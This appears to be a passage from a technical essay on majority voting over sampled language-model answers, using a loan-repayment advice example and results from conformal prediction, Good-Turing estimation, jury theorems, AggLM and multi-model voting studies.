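Taking more samples helps if the margin is reasonably large. With a split of 50% to 30%, 52 samples cost $1.56. The extra samples could also come from other models. On one set of competition problems, Komiyama and colleagues got 93.3% accuracy from a mixture of models, compared with 90.0% from the best single model. But they chose the mixture's weights using problems with known answers, and questions about whether to repay a loan don't have known answers.

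Declining to answer avoids presenting a near-tie as a firm recommendation. It makes sense if a wrong choice could do serious harm and the person can get better help elsewhere. For the loan, it would withhold useful information that the samples may well agree on, such as the £600 of interest at stake.

If the split comes from a missing fact, the model should ask for it. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, offers a way to check for this. The model first writes several clarified versions of the question and then answers each version several times. Azizi measures the disagreement among all the answers, $H_{\text{all}}$, and the average disagreement among answers to the same version, $H_{\text{within}}$. The difference

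$$H_{\text{between}} = H_{\text{all}} - H_{\text{within}}$$

is the disagreement that comes from how the model interprets the question. $H$ stands for entropy, which is zero if all the answers agree and one bit if they split evenly between two plans.

Suppose that in one version of the loan question the person's job is secure, and in another they may soon lose it. If all the answers to the first version recommend investing and all the answers to the second recommend repaying, $H_{\text{all}}$ is one bit and $H_{\text{within}}$ is zero. The person's job security accounts for the whole split, so the model should ask about it. If the answers to each version split evenly between investing and repaying, $H_{\text{all}}$ and $H_{\text{within}}$ are both one bit, and asking about the job would not help. The check only works if the model generates the right clarifications, and Azizi notes that a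 generated clarification may not fully resolve the ambiguity.

The audit by Bakshi and colleagues supports asking a specific question. Their one clarifying question removed nearly all of the swing in advice when the client corrected an answer, and preserved the change when the client confirmed that their attitude to risk had changed. Three extra questions about money were less useful. They reduced the swing for some models, but not detectably relative to how much the advice differed between people. Telling the model that the client's answer might be unreliable had the side effect of raising the recommended stock holding from 4% to 22% for clients who were unwilling to take any risk.

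Another option is to present the alternatives with their shares, for example "four of ten answers recommended repaying in full, three investing and three a mixture". This is more honest than a single confident recommendation, but readers may mistake 40% for the probability that repaying is right, when it is only how often one model gave that advice in a small sample. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, such frequencies were almost unrelated to how physicians were divided. Explaining what each plan depends on would probably help readers more than the percentages.

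### Sets of answers with a guarantee

If the model presents several alternatives, it needs a rule for how many to include. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It determines the size of the set using calibration questions, whose answers are already known.

Azizi applies it to clusters of sampled answers. For each calibration question, the software ranks the clusters from largest to smallest, finds the one that matches the known answer, and adds up the shares of all the clusters ahead of it. This sum is the question's score. It is zero if the right answer is in the largest cluster and gets closer to one the further down the right answer comes. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. For a new question, the set includes every cluster for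 which the total share of the clusters ahead is no more than the threshold. (Azizi's full method also adjusts the threshold for each question according to how uncertain the model is.)

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. In the loan example, repaying in full has no votes ahead of it, so the set includes it. The set also includes the second plan, which has 0.4 of the votes ahead of it, but not the third, which has 0.7 ahead of it. Investing and the mixed plans are tied with three votes each, so a tie rule decides which of them the person sees.

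The 90% is an average over many questions like the calibration questions. It does not mean that this particular set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. A method that does well on easy questions and badly on close ones can still meet the target.

The guarantee also fails if none of the samples contains the right answer, since no choice of clusters can then include it. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 40% of questions, no threshold can reach 90%. Azizi therefore guarantees the target only for questions where the right answer is among the samples. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the sets contained the known answer 65% of the time on average, and 74% for questions where a classifier had predicted that it would be among the samples.

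For advice, the lack of known answers is a bigger obstacle. One could calibrate the method on financial advisers' recommendations. A 90% target would then mean that the set usually contains what an adviser would have said, but this would hold only for clients and advisers like those in the calibration data.

### Plans that no sample mentioned

A small sample often misses some of the answers a model could give. Ten samples have a 60% chance of missing a plan that the model recommends 5% of the time, and a 35% chance of missing one it recommends 10% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the second most common answer is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. If a model's answers follow this pattern and there are more than four of them,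 ten samples are expected to miss at least one.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. One of their methods, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen only once. If $n$ samples contain $k$ different answers, $f_1$ of which occur once, the estimated total is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

When we group the loan answers by both plan and reason, there are five clusters, and only A10 is in a cluster by itself. The estimate is 50/9, or about 5.6, so there may be another plan or reason missing from the samples. If we group by plan alone, no cluster has a single member and the estimate is exactly three, so we have no sign of an unseen plan. If every answer is in its own cluster, as with exact matching, the formula divides by zero.

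McCabe and colleagues therefore combine Good–Turing with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another. They use the result to correct semantic entropy, which small samples tend to underestimate. They tested the correction with five models on four sets of factual questions, using 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, the corrected entropy was closer to the reference than the uncorrected one in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

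The estimate gives the number of missing answers but not what they are. To have a 95% chance of seeing a plan that the model recommends 5% of the time, someone would need 59 samples, which would cost $1.77 at the prices above.

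## Whether the commonest answer is the best justified

With enough samples, a vote reliably finds a model's most common answer. That answer deserves trust only if more common answers are more likely to be right, or at least well justified.

### Why agreement can be evidence

In the problem about Henry's ride, two chains used different arithmetic and both reached 25. An error in either calculation would probably have produced a different number, so the agreement is evidence that both calculations are correct. It is weaker evidence if the chains share a step, because a mistake in that step, such as misreading where Henry first stopped, could lead both to the same wrong number.

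The Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785, shows when counting helps. Suppose an odd number $N$ of voters choose between two options, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{j} p^j (1-p)^{N-j}$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time when $p = 0.6$, but only about 2% of the time when $p = 0.4$.

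*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem: all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, and each picks exactly one of two options. According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), if there are $K$ options and the errors are spread evenly, the right answer needs more than $1/K$ of the votes, so with four options it needs only slightly more than 25%.

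For a single question, samples from one model are independent, because the software draws each one separately. But a question that misleads the model makes every sample more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's jury theorem. But a majority vote over many samples gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so it scores 50%, worse than a single sample.

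Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the independence of voters and their competence are in fundamental tension. The example shows one form of this tension. Within a single question, the samples are independent but may be less than 50% accurate. Across all the questions, their average accuracy is above 50%, but they are no longer independent, because one wrong sample makes the next more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* also describes rival theorems in which even very large groups remain fallible.

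### Where a large vote ends up

A vote over many samples converges on the model's modal answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast. If the model has $m$ possible answers and the most common one leads the next by a margin $d$, a vote of $N$ samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-Nd^2/2}$$

The bound follows from the scores used earlier to compare the leader with a rival, where a vote for the leader scores +1, a vote for the rival −1 and any other vote 0. Each score has an expected value of at least $d$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that $N$ such scores add up to zero or less is at most $e^{-Nd^2/2}$. Adding up this limit for all $m-1$ rivals gives the bound.

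The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so as $N$ grows, accuracy on a question approaches 1 if the model's most common answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a model might answer each of two questions correctly in 30% of its samples. On the first, its errors are spread over seven wrong answers with 10% each. On the second, one wrong answer has 40% and three others have 10% each. The table shows how often the vote is right on each question if ties break at random.

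| Samples | Seven errors at 10% | One error at 40%, three at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 34% | 31% |
| 100 | over 99% | 11% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | under 1% |

Accuracy is the same on both questions with one sample and nearly the same with three. On the second question, it rises slightly at first because the right answer outvotes the three rarer errors before the common error outvotes it. After that, adding samples only makes the vote more certain to return the common error.

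*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows this effect in judgments by GPT-OSS-120B on whether the work of coding agents met particular criteria. The model was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria. On these, a single judgment was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of seven 2.4%. (With nine votes the figure was zero, but this had to happen, because the paper used the same nine runs to decide which criteria belonged in the group.)

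*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a larger drop that is harder to explain. On altered test items about checking mathematical reasoning, majority voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76.30% to 32.04%. The paper attributes such drops to the model consistently applying a wrong rule. But voting over many samples gives the right answer to any question that the model gets right more than half the time. If the score is a plain percentage of correct judgments, voting alone could lower a 76% average only to about 53%, so something else probably differed between the two conditions.

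### Votes that hurt most questions but raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered all 198 questions 64 times. For every question, the study compared the accuracy of a single sample with the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
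| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on most questions falls, because the gains are larger than the losses. If the right answer has a 20% share and loses the vote, accuracy on that question can fall by at most 20 points, but if it has a 34% share and wins, accuracy can rise by 66 points. A few questions in the study gained about that much.

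The study fixed its predictions after looking at 47 questions and then tested them on the other 151, where the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%. The finding is therefore unlikely to come from selective analysis. The high rates are less surprising given the models' low accuracy. Qwen's vote was right on only about 37% of questions and wrong on about 63%, and nearly all of the wrong ones count as harmed, even if the right answer appeared in only a few samples. Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

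The harm would matter less if a user could tell in advance which questions to vote on. The study tried a rule based on agreement, which drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise took a vote of 64. For Qwen this gave 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always taking the full vote. It saved samples, using about 40 per question, but did not avoid the harmful votes. When at least 75% of all of a model's samples agreed, the winning answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, on questions where fewer than half of its samples agreed. (Weighting by the answer token's probability did not look promising either, as described earlier.)

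Similar errors may decide the vote less often when models reason at length. The pattern of errors can decide the vote on problems where fewer than half of a model's samples are right. Althoubi found that switching reasoning on in the Qwen3 models reduced the average share of these problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. The remaining errors were more similar, but there were fewer problems on which this could change the result.

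### Unanimous and wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples to test whether agreement indicates correctness. Participants in a graduate course ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and AIME problems, drawing 50 samples per question. Agreement, the percentage of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer, correlated positively but weakly with whether that answer was right. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

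The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA it reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those cases, barely more than the 48% overall. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, and its most common answer was right in 64% of its high-agreement cases.

Ding then checked three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each.

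| Model | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

Opus resembled gpt-4.1. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, more than the other two models, but its most common answer was right less often than Sonnet's (58% versus 63%). That gap is only two or three of the 48 questions, and Ding could not control the temperature for these models. The check supports the conclusion that strong models can repeat a wrong answer, but it does not support ranking the three.

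Some of the agreement may have been on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's most common choice had the same content as before in only 35% of cases. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, in which case agreement on the correct answer would be scored as an error. The course participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but agreement again exceeded accuracy in a smaller rerun with recorded versions.

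Stronger models make fewer errors, but their errors can still be consistent. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the group behind *NoveltyBench*) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, and the models answered about nine in ten correctly. When the researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, 60% of all errors occurred at a consistency of 80% or more.

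The error rates from these studies do not carry over to advice. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, which concentrates errors on them, and models can favor particular option letters, which free-text answers don't have. Most importantly, nobody can say that 48% of a model's confident advice is wrong without a standard for wrong advice. Voting on advice still converges on the model's most common answer, as long as a rule can determine which answers count as the same. Agreement also still measures how concentrated the model's answers are. If all ten samples recommended investing, the person with the loan would learn much more about the model than about whether to invest.

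### Training a model to overrule the vote

A method that chooses among a model's sampled answers can correct a wrong majority vote only if one of the samples is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 samples from three reasoning models on 150 competition math problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have failed in the other 57%.

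They also drew eight more responses and replaced the winning answer if enough of these agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the result. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Requiring at least six of eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. A program can check the £600 of interest on the loan, but not whether the person should prefer safety to a higher expected return.

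Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model called AggLM to overrule the majority vote when the content of the solutions justifies it. AggLM reads a problem and eight solutions, then writes its own solution. The researchers prompted it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas, with the warning that "any, all, or none of these solutions" may be correct. They used reinforcement learning to reward it when its final answer was correct. The table shows results for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, the small model they trained to make AggLM.

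| Contest | One solution | Vote of 8 | Same model, untrained | AggLM | At least one of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

AggLM beat the vote by 3 to 5 points, and its advantage was largest when the most common answer had few votes. Without training, the same model did worse than the vote on two of the four contests. Reading the solutions gives a model more information than the vote uses, but the model has to be able to judge them.

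The mix of training problems affected how well the model learned to do this. Zhao and colleagues kept every set of solutions in which the majority answer was wrong and added half as many sets in which it was right. On AIME 2025, training only on sets with wrong majorities gave 46.1%, and training on all available sets gave 46.7%. The model apparently needed practice both in rejecting wrong majority answers and in keeping right ones.

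All this depended on about 40,000 math problems with known answers. Such a model could detect that A5, in the loan example, never mentions the risk of losses, or that A1 doesn't account for £8,000. But there is no answer key for the loan, so training can't reward the model for weighing these gaps correctly.

### Passing votes between samples

In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) use a voting method that overrules some majority answers without training or known answers. For each multiple-choice question in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, they drew 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group starts with one vote for its most common answer. It keeps more of that vote if its eight samples agree more, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the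 rest, until all the votes have been assigned to answers.

Embeddings measure how similar the reasoning is. Because all the samples discuss the same question, their raw similarities lay between 0.88 and 0.99. Sakai and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding for the question, which widened the range to between −0.68 and 0.64. Without this step the method did no better than the vote.

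Delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Among the 8,099 questions without a near-unanimous vote, it corrected 366 wrong answers and made 185 right ones wrong. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten gave unrelated arguments while the six gave similar ones, so much of the majority's voting weight went to the minority, which won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

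With some simplifying assumptions, a formula predicts when this happens. Let $k$ groups favor the leading answer and $m$ its rival, with $n = k + m$. Let $\alpha$ be the part of its vote that a group keeps, $r = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, and $\lambda$ the fraction of passed-on weight that crosses to the other side. With $A$ for the leading side and $B$ for the rival, the rival wins if

$$n(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m$$

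We can apply this to the four answers for full repayment and the three for investing, treating each answer as a group. If every answer keeps half its vote, $r$ is 1 on both sides. The answers for repaying give two different reasons, so suppose they pass 40% of their remaining weight to the answers for investing. The answers for investing all give similar reasons, so suppose they pass 20% the other way. The left side is then $7 \times 0.2 = 1.4$, the right side is 1, and investing wins.

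This reverses the argument from Henry's ride, where two different methods made the shared answer more credible. Here, two different arguments weaken the case for repaying. On a multiple-choice test, unrelated arguments for the same option letter may be a sign of guesswork, which would explain why delegation helps there. But freedom from debt and a guaranteed 5% return are both understandable reasons to repay a loan, and they are compatible.

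The method can also fail when the model makes mistakes consistently. On an engineering question that split seven to seven, the answers within the wrong groups were more alike, so those groups kept more of their votes and won. Sakai and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't identify which side is right.

### Asking several models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that errors from different models may be no more independent than errors from repeated samples of one model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about 98.7% of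 the time. Ding also found shared errors across companies: gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of 14 questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use such correlations to improve the vote. Their method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, first records how the models' answers coincide over many questions, for which it needs no answer key. For a new question it estimates how many votes each answer would be expected to get if the models had answered differently, and subtracts that number from the actual votes. If $a_j$ is model $j$'s answer, model $i$'s contribution to the expected votes for an answer $s$ is the average of

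$$P(A_i = s \mid A_j = a)$$

over all the other models $j$ and all the answers $a$ that model $j$ did not give. The answer that most exceeds its expected number of votes wins.

In one example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. If the reliable pair choose one option and the guessers choose the other, an ordinary vote is tied. Over many questions, however, the reliable pair always match each other, while the guessers match other models no more often than chance. Based on these rates of agreement, the reliable pair's option would be expected to get 1.67 votes and the other 2.33. Each got two, so the reliable pair's option wins by exceeding its expected count.

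With four models, the method scored 90.0% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, compared with 89.3% for an ordinary vote. It gained 0.5 to 1.1 points on two other datasets. The best single model scored 91.0% on MMLU, but picking that model in advance requires known answers.

The method adds little when all ten samples come from one model. Ai and colleagues prove that ordinary voting is optimal when all voters are equally accurate, and they give repeated sampling as an example. The proof assumes that the answers are independent once we know which option is right. An attractive wrong option that draws most of the samples breaks this assumption, so the proof does not contradict the GPQA results. The method also needs a fixed list of options, and Ai and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work.

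### The reasons that a vote leaves out

Jury theorems also assume that one of the options is objectively correct. In a book chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind them. If no plan for the £20,000 is correct independently of what the person wants, then $p$, the probability of choosing the correct plan, is undefined and the theorem does not apply.

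We normally judge advice by whether it was justified when it was given, which depends on its reasons and on the facts about the person. Advising someone to invest all the money they need next month is reckless, even if the market then rises. Defining the correct plan as the one that turns out to earn the most would therefore misjudge both reckless advice that happened to turn out well and good advice that turned out badly.

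A vote on conclusions counts all four samples for full repayment without checking their reasons, which are the certain 5% return in A1 and A2 and freedom from debt in A3 and A4. The return is certain only if the lender charges no fee for early repayment. Freedom from debt matters only if the loan bothers this person, and nothing in the question indicates that it does. If the loan doesn't bother them, the reason given in A3 and A4 doesn't apply, which leaves full repayment with two votes, fewer than the three for investing or the three for mixed plans. The case for investing depends on whether the person can leave the money alone for years and bear a loss, which is also unknown.

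Two reasons for the same plan also can't check each other the way two calculations of the same number can. Each method for Henry's ride answers the whole question, so each can be checked against the other. Whether repaying saves 5% has no bearing on whether the person dislikes debt. If both reasons are true, the case for repaying is stronger than with only one, but agreement among samples on the plan is no evidence that either reason is true.

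The vote count probably does partly reflect the reasons for each plan, because the model writes out arguments as it works towards a recommendation, and a plan with several good arguments in its favor can come up in more ways. But the count also reflects training. As shown earlier, tuning can turn a slight preference into nearly unanimous samples without making the preferred plan any better justified. In the loan example, a lead of four votes to three is even weaker evidence that the leading answer is the best justified.

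### Judging the reasons

If justification depends on reasons, the obvious alternative to counting answers is to evaluate the arguments and return the best-supported plan. The strongest objection is that the judge, whether a person or a model, can make mistakes. The judge may prefer an argument because it is long, fluent or familiar, whereas counting at least treats all samples alike.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this objection. In the study, three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions with known answers. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone model was right in 25.5% of these cases. When a language model acted as judge, reading the debates and deciding whether to overrule the majority, it introduced more errors than it corrected. He, Qiao and colleagues suggest that the judge shares the debaters'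 blind spots.

A simpler statistical classifier did better. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone model kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. When the classifier overruled the majority and one side was right, the lone model was the one that was right 81.2% of the time. Eight of the features came from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning, so the classifier still relied partly on a model's judgment. The researchers trained it on questions with known answers and chose how readily it should overrule the majority separately for each dataset.

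Taking a vote among several judgments does not solve the problem either, because it has the same limit as voting on the advice. If a model usually prefers the wrong argument, repeated judgments converge on that preference, as GPT-OSS-120B's did on the coding criteria.

But the arguments still matter when the judge is fallible, and so does the choice of what to have judged. Much of the case for each plan consists of smaller claims that are easier to check than the plan itself, and checking them doesn't require a model to decide whether A1 or A5 is the better answer. Software can compute the interest, the loan agreement shows whether there is an early repayment charge, and the person knows whether their job is secure and whether the debt keeps them awake at night.

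Some disagreement will remain after these checks. Two people with the same income, loan and plans could reasonably differ on how much risk to take for a higher expected return. If a judge or a vote settles this for them, it replaces their preference with another. A judge can at least output the preference it applied and the reasons for it, which the person can then reject, whereas a vote gives only a count, such as four to three, without reasons.

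### Minority views

Voting also makes the advice that people receive as a group more uniform. Suppose 1,000 people in similar circumstances ask about such a loan, and the model recommends full repayment 40% of the time, investing 30% and a mix of the two 30%. With one sample per person, about 400 are told to repay in full, 300 to invest and 300 to do some of both. With a vote over 400 samples for each person, about 984 are told to repay in full. Only about 16 are given either of the other two plans, although the model recommends one or the other in 60% of samples.

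Voting filters out rare answers, which is useful when those answers are mistakes. If 3% of samples miscalculate the interest, a vote keeps that error from nearly every user. But voting selects only by frequency, so it also filters out rare views that are defensible. In the court cases studied by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, a vote would have removed the less frequent verdict even where a legal expert found no fault with the analysis behind it. In the medical cases studied by Chandak and colleagues, the models were often unanimous where physicians were divided, so some defensible views were missing before any vote.

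However, random variation is a poor way to preserve minority views. The 300 people told to invest do not benefit from others being told to repay. Each sees one recommendation, picked by chance, with no sign that the model often gives another. Users would benefit from learning that investing is a serious alternative and what would make it the better choice for them. Neither voting nor a single sample gives them that information.

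Favoring the minority on principle would also be a mistake. In the debates that He and colleagues studied, the lone dissenting model was wrong about three times as often as it was right. An unusual recommendation needs the same scrutiny as a popular one, especially about whether its reasons hold for the person who asked.

### Why the winning text won

Suppose the vote selects full repayment and the software returns A1 to represent it. The person reads that they should repay the loan because this is a certain 5% return. That may be an accurate argument for repaying, but it doesn't explain why the software returned A1. It did so because four of the ten samples recommended full repayment, two of them for a different reason, and it picked A1 from that group.

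This matters if the person relies on the stated reason. No step of the vote compared a guaranteed 5% with the expected return on investments, but the person might think that one did and that the 5% was more attractive. If A3 had represented the group, the same vote would have appeared to rest on the value of being debt-free.

ModeX selects a text because it shares words with other texts, which has even less to do with the argument in it. With AggLM, the same model decides on the answer and writes the solution, so the decision and the reasons at least come from the same process. But its training rewarded only the final answer, so the reward doesn't ensure that the written reasons led to the decision. The same doubt applies to A1 alone, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its recommendation.

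Showing the vote shares, as suggested earlier for split votes, would not fully correct this impression. A note would also have to give the reasons, for example that two of the four votes for repaying in full were based on the certain return and two on being free of debt. The software can produce this note from the clusters with almost no extra work if it recorded the reasons before counting the votes.
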